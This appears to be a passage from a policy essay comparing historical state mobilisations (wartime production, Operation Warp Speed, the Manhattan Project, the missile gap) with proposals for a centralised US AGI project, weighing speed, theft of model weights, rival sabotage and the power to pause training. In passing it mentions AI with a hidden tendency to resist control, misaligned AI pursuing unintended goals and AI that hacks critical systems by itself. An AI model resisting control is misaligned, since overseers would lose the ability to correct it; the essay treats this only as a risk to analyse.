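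Vaccines were a harder test because nobody knew in early 2020 whether one would work. Operation Warp Speed, the federal vaccine programme, backed six companies and agreed to buy doses before trials had finished. Pfizer, for example, was to receive $1.95 billion for its first 100 million doses if regulators authorised the vaccine. The Hudson Institute considers these purchase commitments central to the programme because they gave companies a reason to build capacity early, and says agencies have rarely used them for anything else.

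Officials used compulsion mainly to get supplies. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in early 2021 that officials had put priority ratings on 18 supply contracts for vaccine makers by December 2020. By 31 January 2021 the companies had released 63.7 million doses, about 32 per cent of the 200 million due by the end of March. This was fewer than a steady pace would have produced, but the pandemic had reached most of the country less than a year earlier.

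Some other products had to wait while manufacturers made vaccines. In December 2020, Horizon Therapeutics warned of a shortage of Tepezza, its drug for thyroid eye disease, because a contractor that made it had to give vaccine orders priority. If an AI developer had to give most of its computing power to the government, hospitals and businesses that depended on its models could face a similar shortage.

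It is also unclear how much capacity outlasted the emergency. The Hudson Institute found few assessments of whether spending under the Act had strengthened the medical supply chain, and noted that agencies often did not know how to pass a priority rating down to suppliers. The Act had a better record in metals during the Korean War, when American aluminium capacity grew from 720,000 tons a year in 1950 to 1.5 million in 1954.

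### Four conditions for success, applied to AI

The successful mobilisations had a known product, a measurable output, a physical bottleneck that officials could relieve and a guaranteed buyer. The entries in the table are rough judgements of how these mobilisations compare with what a government might want from AI.

| | Known product | Measurable output | Physical bottleneck | Guaranteed buyer |
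|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail freight, 1918 | Yes | Cars and tonnage moved | Cars, track and terminals | The government guaranteed income |
| Weapons, 1942–45 | Mostly | Tanks, ships and aircraft | Metals and factories | Yes |
| Ventilators, 2020 | Yes | Machines delivered | Parts and assembly lines | Yes |
| Vaccines, 2020 | Not at first | Doses that passed trials | Supplies and factories | Yes |
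| AI chips and electricity | Yes | Chips and megawatts | Factories and power lines | Mostly private buyers |
| A more capable model | No | Partly, through tests | Only in part | Mostly private buyers |
| A reliably safe model | No | Poorly | Only in part | Weak demand |

A mobilisation needs a known product as well as money and a guaranteed buyer. In July 1917 Congress gave the army $640 million for aircraft, but no American-designed fighter fought at the front before the war ended. Aircraft were changing quickly, and the Americans had little experience making military ones.

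Chips and electricity come closest to the wartime cases. An official can order a particular chip or a set amount of generating capacity, and can check whether it arrives. The main difficulty is speed, because an advanced chip factory usually takes several years to build. A government that started one today would get no chips from it within the six to nine months that David Sacks says America is ahead. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and the American government can't compel factories there.

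Reassigning existing chips would be faster, and would resemble the Railroad Administration's pooling of freight cars. But freight cars could run on almost any line, while a large training run works best on thousands of chips in one place with very fast connections. Officials could quickly give one project the use of a big data centre, but they would gain much less by combining the spare chips in fifty small ones.

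A guaranteed buyer would also matter less for chips than it did for bombers. The Defense Plant Corporation had to build factories because private investors wouldn't. AI developers have committed enormous sums to computing, which they expect to pay for from commercial sales. Public money would matter more if investors lost confidence, or if the government wanted capacity that had no commercial use.

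Research fits the conditions less well, since nobody can write an exact specification for the next frontier model. The vaccine programme shows that a government can still mobilise research if it backs several approaches and has a good way to tell which ones worked. For vaccines, clinical trials do this by comparing how many people fell ill with and without the vaccine. AI developers can at least test whether a new model writes better software than the old one, so a government could set up a similar contest for capability.

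Safety has no equivalent of that trial. A model that behaves well in every test may behave differently once people use it for something new, and loss of control, the danger that most worries experts, may never have happened. A government could promise to buy a safe model, but it would not know whether it had received one. It would do better to commission narrower work with results that people can check, such as securing model weights against theft. A guaranteed buyer could help a good deal with such work, because commercial customers have less reason to pay for protection against risks that fall mainly on other people.

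### Mobilising for less

All of these mobilisations aimed to increase output. Officials imposed restraints, such as the halt to car production, to free materials and workers for other uses. In October 1942 the War Production Board closed most of the country's gold mines so that miners and equipment could move to more useful metals. The Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that the owners were not entitled to compensation, because the government had neither occupied the mines nor used them. A developer that lost money because of an order to stop training might also be denied compensation, although the Court relied heavily on the country having been at war.

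Companies also had strong reasons to cooperate with these programmes, since they got contracts and profits, and most people wanted to win the war or end the pandemic. Even so, Financial History reports that the patriotic spirit that had made railway controls tolerable disappeared after the Armistice in 1918. A pause in AI development would offer developers no comparable reward, and it might have to last for years without a clear sign that the danger had passed.

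Wartime methods could help somewhat in restraining AI development. A board that decides how many chips each developer may buy could also reduce the number, and it would need much the same information about who has them. However, a steel mill's customers used up their metal and had to buy more every quarter, which gave officials repeated control over them, whereas chips last for several years. Cutting off new supplies would limit the growth of AI, but a developer with a large cluster could keep training models on it, so the government would also have to supervise how developers used the chips they already owned.

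## What does the nuclear precedent show about state monopoly and mistaken race fears?

The US government left industry in private hands in most of its wartime mobilisations, but it paid for the whole atomic bomb programme and owned the main plants. After the war it made itself the only lawful owner of fissile material. The programme began because scientists feared that Germany would build a bomb first, but Germany was not seriously trying to build one. Advocates of an AI Manhattan Project tend to mention how fast the original moved and leave out the mistake about Germany.

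### How the Army built the bomb

The Army Corps of Engineers created the Manhattan Engineer District in June 1942, according to Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan Project?*, and General Leslie Groves took charge that September. His contractors built plants to enrich uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and reactors to make plutonium at Hanford, Washington. A laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bombs.

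The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, just under 1 per cent of US spending on the war. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, found from a once-secret personnel report that the workforce peaked at 125,310 in June 1944. Turnover was so high that about half a million people worked on the project before the war ended. Construction at Hanford lost a fifth of its workers in an average month. Los Alamos never had more than a couple of thousand workers, so most of the effort went into making bomb material rather than research.

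Groves relied on private companies to build and run the plants. He asked the chemical company Du Pont to produce plutonium, and it agreed reluctantly, since critics had called it a "merchant of death" after the First World War. Du Pont refused any profit. The Department of Energy's history records that the government covered its costs, paid a fixed fee of one dollar and kept all the patents. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reports that Du Pont later accepted the same terms for another atomic plant. By then, General Electric was running Hanford. Du Pont could afford to work for a dollar because it had a large chemicals business, but a frontier AI developer that gave up the profit on its models would have little other income.

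Workers on the atomic bomb project learned only what their own jobs required, its funding came from hidden budgets, and very few members of Congress knew what the money was for. Even so, counterintelligence agents handled more than 1,500 cases of information reaching unauthorized people and about 100 cases of suspected espionage, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). The project's own historians wrote in 1944 that prompt action had stopped spies from obtaining anything substantial (Aftergood 2014, *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*).

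They were wrong. Gibson, writing for Los Alamos National Laboratory, names four men who worked there and passed secrets to the Soviet Union: the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, the machinist David Greenglass, and the technician Oscar Seborer, whose spying became public only in 2019. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb similar to the one dropped on Nagasaki.

In a 1946 letter, Groves told his civilian successor that he had cleared some people despite "considerable doubt" about their loyalty, because the project could not do without their knowledge (reproduced in Wellerstein 2012, *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*). A state AI project would face the same choice between strict vetting and needed expertise, and the choice would probably be harder because much of the field's talent comes from abroad.

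### A monopoly in law, and its partial end

After the war, Congress had to decide who would own the plants and the secrets. Many of the project's scientists campaigned against an early bill because it would have let military officers keep a large role. The Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946, instead put the Atomic Energy Commission, made up of five civilians, in charge.

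The Act made the government the owner of all fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Anyone who already had some had to hand it over for compensation. With small exceptions for research, only the Commission could own the plants that made it, though companies continued to run them under contract.

The Act also reversed the usual rule that information is public unless an official classifies it. Information about making atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using it for power was secret from the start, even if the person who worked it out had never held a government job, and it stayed secret until the Commission released it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Anyone who passed it on with intent to harm the United States could be sentenced to death.

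The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the born-secret rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. A law that made AI research born secret would face the same constitutional question, and thousands of papers on how to train large models are already public.

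By 1954 the monopoly was less useful to the government, because the Soviet Union already had the bomb, and its drawbacks had grown. The Soviet Union and Britain were building nuclear power stations, and President Dwight Eisenhower wanted American companies to invest their own money in reactors at home and sell reactors to allies. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own and operate reactors under a licence from the Commission, and gave them access to some of the secret information they needed. The government kept ownership of the fuel until Congress changed that rule in 1964.

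Companies were slow to accept the offer, partly because no insurer would fully cover a serious accident. In 1957 Congress capped liability at $560 million per accident and promised to pay most of it. The government kept its monopoly over nuclear weapons, but within about a decade it went from owning civilian nuclear power to licensing it and accepting part of the liability. It made this change when it began to want commercial investment in nuclear power. AI already has commercial investment.

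### The German bomb that wasn't coming

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. Scientists who had fled Hitler for Britain and America assumed that their former colleagues would also see that fission could be used to make a bomb. In the summer of 1942, Arthur Compton, who ran the American bomb project's Chicago laboratory, warned that Germany could drop atomic bombs in 1943.

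Germany's leaders decided against a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in the same month that the US Army created the Manhattan District. Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl describe that decision in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022). Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists he consulted expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the country needed the labour and raw materials for other weapons. Germany continued modest research on reactors.

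The Allies learned this gradually. British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that the German work was making no real progress. Groves replied in January 1944 that he could not treat this as final while definite possibilities remained, since not finding a bomb project did not prove there was none. He also sent his own investigators, the Alsos mission, into Europe behind the advancing armies to seize papers, laboratories and scientists. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded in November 1944 that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. Time reported that he told the Senate after the war that leading German physicists had thought such weapons "a hundred years away". That is hard to reconcile with the advice Speer received.

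The project continued through Germany's surrender in May 1945, and in August the United States used the bombs against Japan, which had no serious nuclear programme of its own. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team, is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos once the German danger had gone. He sailed for England on Christmas Eve 1944. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 article, he recalls Groves remarking over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets.

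According to Rotblat, the colleagues who stayed most often said they wanted to see whether the calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. Rotblat's account of his own departure may be too simple. Wellerstein reports that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, argues he was partly pushed out, because he was still a Polish citizen and the British wanted to settle a quarrel with Groves over foreigners on their team. But that doesn't affect what Rotblat said about his colleagues, and nobody disputes that almost all of them stayed.

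Groves had reasons to finish the bomb that did not depend on Germany. The war with Japan was continuing, and most of the money had been spent on plants that were about to start producing. A state AI project could acquire similar reasons. If a government started its project because it feared a Chinese one, and then learned that China had none, it would already have the data centres, the staff and a half-trained model.

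### Counting missiles that did not exist

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, two months later. Many Americans concluded that the Soviets were ahead in missiles, or soon would be, and John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

The table compares American forecasts of Soviet ICBMs with later figures. The forecasts for 1960 come from the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, and the others come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a memorandum prepared for a senior intelligence official.

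| Forecast | CIA | Army and Navy | Air Force | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For 1960, made in late 1957 | 100 | Not given | 500 | 2 deployed |
| For mid-1961, made in 1960 | 150 | 50 | 200 | 10–25 launchers (estimate of September 1961) |
| For mid-1963, made in 1960 | 400 | 200 | 700 | 75–125 launchers (forecast of September 1961) |

The later figures for 1961 and 1963 are from the National Intelligence Estimate that ended the scare, reprinted in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*. Better intelligence, including photographs from the first spy satellites, had let analysts identify actual launch sites. Belfield and Ruhl quote Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear planner, as saying that this estimate put the Soviet force at "exactly four" missiles. The document itself gives 10 to 25 launchers, with possibly only a few ready to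 fire. The United States was ahead on either figure, since it had about 40 ICBMs in service by Ellsberg's count.

The mistake came partly from confusing how many missiles the Soviets could build with how many they were likely to build. Until January 1960, the Pentagon gave Congress estimates of how many they could build, and people compared these with the number the United States planned to have. Even after the method changed, the CIA's forecast for mid-1961 was still at least six times too high.

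Self-interest also contributed to the overestimates. The Air Force, which wanted money for its own missiles, consistently gave the highest estimates of Soviet missile strength, and Kennedy preferred them. Even in September 1961, the Air Force's intelligence chief dissented from the new estimate and claimed the Soviets had about 50 launchers. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the error by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages". He told his son that the important thing was for Americans to believe in Soviet power.

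### Was it reasonable to be afraid?

Belfield and Ruhl think both scares did lasting harm. The rush to build ICBMs hastened the time when a president would have only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. Without the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union would have had no bomb design to steal.

They accept, though, that the scientists were right to press ahead in 1942, given what little they knew. They put the project's share of American output at 0.4 per cent in 1944. Even a one-in-ten chance of a German bomb would have justified spending that much to avoid a Nazi monopoly. The case for continuing at full speed was much weaker by late 1944.

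The missile scare was also less foolish than it looks from the ICBM numbers alone. The estimate that cut those numbers also confirmed that the Soviets had some 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Western Europe. By about 1970 the Soviet Union did have more ICBMs than the United States. The warnings may only have been premature, but Kennedy's large missile buildup in the meantime gave Moscow a good reason to catch up, and the two explanations are hard to separate.

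The Soviet Union did work on an atomic bomb, and Wellerstein cites estimates that the project employed about 600,000 people, a share of the population similar to the American project's. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, so the American government would have been wrong to conclude from the German case that rivals never race.

The case for racing as insurance against a rival is weaker for AI. In 1942 a false alarm would mostly have wasted money and labour, but hurrying AI development also raises the risk of a catastrophic accident. The bomb's designers did consider one such accident, that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they could calculate from known physics that it would not. AI developers have no such calculation for loss of control. Uncertainty about China is therefore a good reason to spend more on intelligence gathering, which costs little and carries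 no such danger, but a less convincing reason to rush.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States also tried to put the bomb under international control. A report by Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who later chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed a world authority that would own or manage uranium mines and every plant capable of making bomb material. Any country found running such a plant itself would be breaking the rules, so inspectors would not need to guess at its intentions.

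Bernard Baruch, a financier Truman had chosen as his delegate, presented a stricter version to the United Nations on 14 June. Violators would face punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto, and the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban and destroy the weapons first and settle the controls afterwards.

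Both governments said they feared the bomb, and each plan required the other side to take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and abandon its own project while the Americans still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs and rely on Soviet promises. Neither side had earned much trust. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, during the talks. The UN's atomic commission approved Baruch's plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but without Soviet agreement the plan never took effect.

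Some historians doubt that either government wanted a deal, in which case no wording would have produced one. But the order of the steps was still an obstacle, and it would be one in any agreement to slow down AI. The country in the lead would want checks before it stopped, and the country behind would suspect that the checks were a way to spy on it. Later nuclear agreements did better when states could check compliance from outside each other's territory. The 1963 treaty against testing in the air, under water and in space depended on instruments that could detect explosions from far away, but training an AI model leaves no fallout for such instruments to detect.

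### How AI differs

| | Nuclear weapons in the 1940s | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who developed it | University scientists, then a state project | Mostly private companies, drawing on publicly funded research |
| Commercial use | None at first | Extensive |
| Ease of copying | A stolen design still needed years of industrial work | Stolen weights need only suitable chips |
| Visibility of inputs | Uranium mines and enormous special-purpose plants | Visible data centres, with hidden activity inside |
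| Number of holders | One state until 1949 | Several companies, and anyone who downloads an open model |

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 mostly confirmed the US government's ownership of things it had already paid for. There was no private atomic industry to buy out and there were no existing customers, whereas frontier AI already has private owners and customers.

The most important difference for security is that an AI model can be copied and a bomb can't. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of a working bomb, and historians usually think that espionage saved it a year or two, but it still had to find uranium, build reactors and separate plutonium. A spy who stole a model's weights would have the finished product. If a state AI project leaked as badly as Los Alamos did, it could lose its lead within hours, at least until it trained a better model.

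AI also lacks an obvious thing to count. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* points out that people could tell who was ahead in earlier arms races by counting battleships, missiles or bombs. Satellites settled the question of the missile gap by making such a count possible, but they can't show what the computers in a data centre are running. Belfield and Ruhl cite the engineer Missy Cummings, who warns that a country could easily fake progress in AI and lead its rivals to try to copy abilities that nobody has. Khrushchev's bluff about missiles lasted about four years, and a similar one about AI might last longer.

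However, anyone can test the models that companies release, so rivals can learn a good deal from them. Rivals know less about what developers have not released, and a secret state project would leave them knowing even less.

### Does the state always take control in the end?

In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, a preprint written soon after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, Grogan (2026) argues that governments have taken authority over the national security applications of "every dual-use technology that materially alters the calculus of state power." His examples are nuclear technology, the internet, space launch, telecommunications and cryptography, and he expects AI to follow.

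The last part of the rule makes exceptions hard to find. Governments run armies, so they will control the military use of almost anything, even lorries and tinned food. Grogan says he means control over strategic uses rather than ownership of the technology. In that sense, the rule probably applies to AI, but it gives no reason to expect a government to own OpenAI or decide what it may train.

One of Grogan's own examples, encryption, contradicts the stronger claim that the state ends up controlling the technology itself. The US government classed strong encryption as a munition and in 1993 proposed a chip that would let officials with legal authority unscramble private calls. Companies and customers rejected the chip, programmers spread encryption software over the internet, and by 2000 the government had relaxed most of its export limits. Radio is another exception. The Navy took over commercial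 stations in 1917 and wanted to keep control after the war, but Congress refused, and the stations returned to private control in 1920.

Like encryption, AI is software that businesses want and anyone can copy. The largest models are easier to control than encryption because they still need a great many advanced chips, which are closer to uranium in that a government can monitor them. But hardly anyone outside the government had a use for enriched uranium in 1946, while a state that tried to own every advanced AI chip would have to take them from thousands of businesses that already depend on them.

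## Would one state-run project be safer or faster than competing companies?

The nuclear precedent doesn't oblige the US government to take over frontier AI, but some people think it should, or will have to, replace today's competing companies with a centralised project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for one. The most official call for a national programme comes from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission.

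### Two calls for a Manhattan Project

*IV. The Project*, a chapter of Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, predicts that the United States will have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner meant this mainly as a forecast. He thinks officials will step in once they understand what the companies are building, much as they responded to Covid-19, late and then all at once. He doesn't expect the military to employ the researchers, but doesn't rule it out. He imagines a joint venture of AI developers, cloud companies and the government, similar to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The developers would merge into it more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site.

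Aschenbrenner also thinks leaving superintelligence to private companies would be worse. He expects it to be the most powerful weapon in the world, at least at first, and doesn't want a chief executive to command it. He argues that elected governments have controlled armies for centuries, while the special governance arrangements of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested". He also says private companies can't protect their models from Chinese spies, and competitors will find it hard to slow down together when safety requires it.

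The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission put more emphasis on winning. All twelve members approved its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), and the first of the report's 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a programme for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission proposed that Congress let the government sign large multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and that the defence secretary give AI supplies a DX rating, the higher of the two ratings for orders under the Defense Production Act. The recommendation compares the programme to the Manhattan Project, but neither measure would merge the companies, and the recommendation contains no safety measures.

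### Which predictions have held

Aschenbrenner gave dates, so we can compare some of his predictions with events up to early December 2026. The prediction about leaks comes from the summary in Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024).

| Prediction | When | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Frightening demonstrations, such as AI that hacks critical systems by itself | Before the mood in Washington changed | Largely held: Claude Mythos Preview and the Hugging Face breach |
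| Fear in Washington, and serious talk of an AGI Manhattan Project | Around 2026–27 | Partly held: the White House formed the Super Intelligence Force, but to review policy |
| Key research breakthroughs leak to the Chinese Communist Party | By June 2026 | Unknown |
| Developers merge into a national effort | Late 2026 to 2028 | Not yet |
| Congress provides trillions of dollars | Late 2026 to 2028 | Not yet; private investors are paying |

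He was right that AI would alarm officials, but so far they have responded with reviews and voluntary agreements. About two years remain for the rest of his prediction to come true.

The prediction about leaks is hard to check because a successful thief has no reason to announce the theft. David Sacks's estimate that the United States leads China by six to nine months is weak evidence against the regular theft of finished models. A country that could copy the best American weights as soon as they were finished would not have to be months behind, though it might keep the copies for its spies and soldiers.

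Critics had other reasons for doubt in 2024. Kannegieter (2024) said the essay's claim that AGI could arrive by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny, and Axios noted that Aschenbrenner was an AI investor. AI has since advanced quickly enough that the weakest part of his forecast now seems to be the prediction that alarm would lead to a merger, rather than his dates for the technology.

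The Commission made a recommendation rather than a forecast, but it evidently thought that reaching AGI fast enough would take public money. Axios (2025) reported that commissioners were still promoting the idea in February 2025, when the administration and Congress preferred little government intervention. In 2026 alone, investors have put more than $200 billion into OpenAI and Anthropic. The closest the government has come to the proposed programme is the Genesis Mission, in which companies keep their own models and staff.

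### Is a single project inevitable?

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson dispute the argument that a single project is coming anyway, so it is sensible to start early and design it well. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they call a rough research note, they consider three reasons why a merger might be unavoidable.

Training may become too expensive for more than one project. Hadshar and Davidson reply that a second project can be profitable whenever the revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it. If training cost $100 billion and the market was worth $250 billion, two developers could split the revenue and still make $25 billion each. The leading developer might also get so far ahead, once AI does most AI research, that nobody could compete. Regulators could prevent this by making the leader sell cheap access to models nearly as good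 as its best, or sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the computing power used for its best.

The third reason is that the government will want control for national security. But it can get a good deal of control through contracts, and the events of 2026 support this. Officials kept the Fable 5 model off the market for a time and got early access to other models without merging the companies.

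Hadshar and Davidson say it is very unclear whether a merger would be desirable. They tentatively guess that it would do more harm than good, chiefly because it would concentrate so much power. That guess depends partly on their view that the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) is below 10 per cent. Someone who puts that chance at 50 per cent could accept most of their analysis and still want one project.

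### Fewer races at home, and perhaps a sharper one abroad

The best argument for merging American developers is that competition makes them less careful, and a single project would have no domestic competitors. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out, for example, that Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had also dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate.

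Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would remove less of this pressure than it seems. Teams inside one project may still compete, and regulation could restrain separate companies without a merger. Competition can also improve safety. Developers look for faults in each other's models, publish safety research to appear responsible, and may win customers with a safer product. But customers often won't be able to tell which product is safer when it comes to the worst dangers. A business will notice if a model gives bad advice, but probably not if it has a hidden tendency to resist control.

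Merging American developers could lengthen or shorten the country's lead over China. If the merger sped up American work, the bigger lead might reduce the pressure to cut corners. But China might merge its own developers in response. If the American merger gained four months and the Chinese merger gained six, an American lead of eight months would shrink to six.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that supporters of racing tend to treat the rival's behaviour as fixed. They concede that the United States might be right to race if China were certain to do so, but they find that certainty implausible and think each country's choices affect the other's. They define racing as developing AI mainly to be first. By that definition, the Commission's programme would be a race by design, whereas a project that officials created to control dangerous models would not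 have to be.

There is fairly good evidence that domestic competition weakens safety commitments. It is less clear how China would respond if the United States merged its AI developers into one state-run project. Stalin ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb after the American bomb had succeeded, but China's leaders have so far preferred to steer their AI companies, and nobody knows whether an American merger would change their minds.

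### Would a rival sabotage the project?

China could also try to stop an American project instead of catching up with it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect a rival to do this. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time. Their reasoning is close to Katzke and Futerman's. A state would feel threatened by another state's bid for dominance whether that state succeeded or lost control of its AI, so it might covertly sabotage training runs and, if necessary, attack the data centres.

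They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already exists between the leading AI powers. In their view, the threat of sabotage should deter each power from trying for a monopoly. To keep the arrangement stable, they recommend that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside.

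If they are right, a centralised project is a dangerous way to seek a lead. A secret national programme with the president's backing would leave much less doubt about its aims than a company training a model to sell to businesses.

States have sabotaged each other's weapons programmes. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Hendrycks and colleagues note that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They decided against it, and China tested a bomb in 1964, so this example suggests that leaders discuss preventive attacks more readily than they order them.

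Barnett and Scher doubt that mutual sabotage would stay stable. Each state must be able to see how far the other's project has advanced and to damage it if it goes too far, and both abilities could disappear if training no longer required many thousands of advanced chips. Each project's security would also have to keep out terrorists while still letting in a foreign intelligence service. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as lower under mutual sabotage than under an American national project, but the risk of war as equally high in both.

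A centralised project would be even harder for foreign rivals to observe, because one of its main purposes is to keep their spies out. Rivals would also have no obvious moment to attack. Everyone can recognise a nuclear launch, but AI improves gradually, and the training run that leads to dominance may look much like the one before it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the catastrophic risks from AI. They allow that carefully designed deterrence might be part of an alternative to racing, but put more hope in cooperation. A project shared by several governments might alarm outsiders less if they could join it. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores that idea, but it is mostly unfinished work that Forethought doesn't plan to continue.

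MAIM is therefore still largely conjecture. It plausibly explains why a rival would want to sabotage an American project, but it does little to show whether a nuclear-armed rival would dare to.

### Protecting the weights

Aschenbrenner thinks the risk of theft is almost enough by itself to justify a state project. He thinks a private company probably couldn't protect its model weights once stealing them became the top priority of China's intelligence service. He says protecting them would require strict vetting, constant monitoring, work in sealed rooms, limits on researchers' freedom to leave, and guards at the data centres. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further, claiming that Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier developer already. But it also warns that a national project would be hard to set up and secure.

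Hastings-Woodhouse cites a more cautious report from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that often advises the US military. RAND found that companies may need government help to stop theft by a determined state.

Government help doesn't require a merger, however. Hadshar and Davidson think officials could provide strong security to several companies, or demand it, since developers with so much money at stake would pay for much of it themselves. They accept that one project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to spend on each. But a very large project would have more staff and buildings to watch and be a more tempting target, so attacks might be more serious and come sooner.

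Suppose, for example, that spies have a 10 per cent chance each year of stealing the weights from each of five companies. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 41 per cent. A single project would be less likely to suffer a theft unless spies were more than about four times as likely to succeed against it as against any one company. But spies who broke into the project would get the country's best model, while those who broke into one of the companies might get only the third-best.

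Neither governments nor companies have a reassuring record on security. In March 2024, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying the company's confidential files on AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese firms. Soviet spies worked at Los Alamos throughout its most important years. In 2015, the US federal personnel agency revealed that hackers had taken the records of about 21.5 million people, most of whom had applied for background checks.

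There is good evidence that the threat is real and that companies need help with it. It is much less certain that only a merged project could resist it. It seems reasonable to guess, as Hadshar and Davidson do, that a merger would do more to keep weights away from criminals and small states than from China, which has the skill and the strongest motive to steal them.

### Pooled chips and slower decisions

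Aschenbrenner wants the project to use every chip it can find. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, investment in AI training has doubled every year for nearly a decade. If that continues, a project that combined the budgets of four equal companies could spend as much on training now as each company alone could in two years.

The merged project would gain this advantage only once, though. Suppose that money accounts for half of all progress, so the two years of extra spending are worth one year of research. If the merged project then worked a quarter more slowly than the separate companies, it would lose three months a year, and its advantage would be gone in four years. If it worked at half their speed, the advantage would last two years. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why pooling makes more sense for a government that expects superintelligence very soon than for one that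 expects a long competition.

The initial gain from combining four developers would probably be smaller than their total budget suggests. Developers use many of their chips to serve customers, so a project that took those chips would have to cut off businesses that help pay for them. The chips are also in many places, which limits how many a single training run could use.

Hadshar and Davidson give several reasons why the merged project might then be slow. It would probably be more bureaucratic, and fewer separate teams would mean fewer new ideas. China might also try to hold it back, for example by blockading Taiwan to cut off its chip supply. Some researchers would probably leave and take unwritten knowledge with them.

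Aschenbrenner concedes much of this. He expects the government to be late and clumsy, and recalls that early in the atomic programme the physicist Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 for his research, after months of waiting. He answers that companies would do most of the work as contractors, which he calls an unusually large private role for a project building something comparable to a weapon of mass destruction. That might well preserve the companies' working habits, but the more they keep their own managers and methods, the less the project differs from ordinary defence contracts.

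There is no direct evidence about speed, because no government has merged competing AI developers. The closest case is probably Google's merger of its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023. Google has remained among the leading developers since, which suggests that two large research groups can be combined without ruining them. But both laboratories already belonged to the same company, their staff didn't need security clearances, and the merged laboratory still competed with OpenAI.

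### Who would stop the project?

A single project has one clear safety advantage, which is that its leaders could halt a dangerous training run without worrying that a domestic competitor would continue. Aschenbrenner imagines safety tests giving ambiguous results and officials having to decide whether to delay the next run by three months. A company might lose its position by waiting that long, but a project six to nine months ahead of China could wait and still be ahead. He thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow for such decisions if AI were changing every week.

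But leaders who can stop a project may not want to. Officials would probably have created a state-run project to beat China, and Hadshar and Davidson think this could make a pause politically harder even if the US lead had grown. Military priorities could also make a pause harder. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on the company's model.

Secrecy would remove some outside checks too. In 2026 the public learned about the Hugging Face breach and the false visa applications, and officials responded by asking for better controls. A secret project could classify incidents like these, and no competitor would have the expertise or the motive to expose them. Competition also doesn't always prevent a pause. OpenAI temporarily stopped part of its training after the breach.

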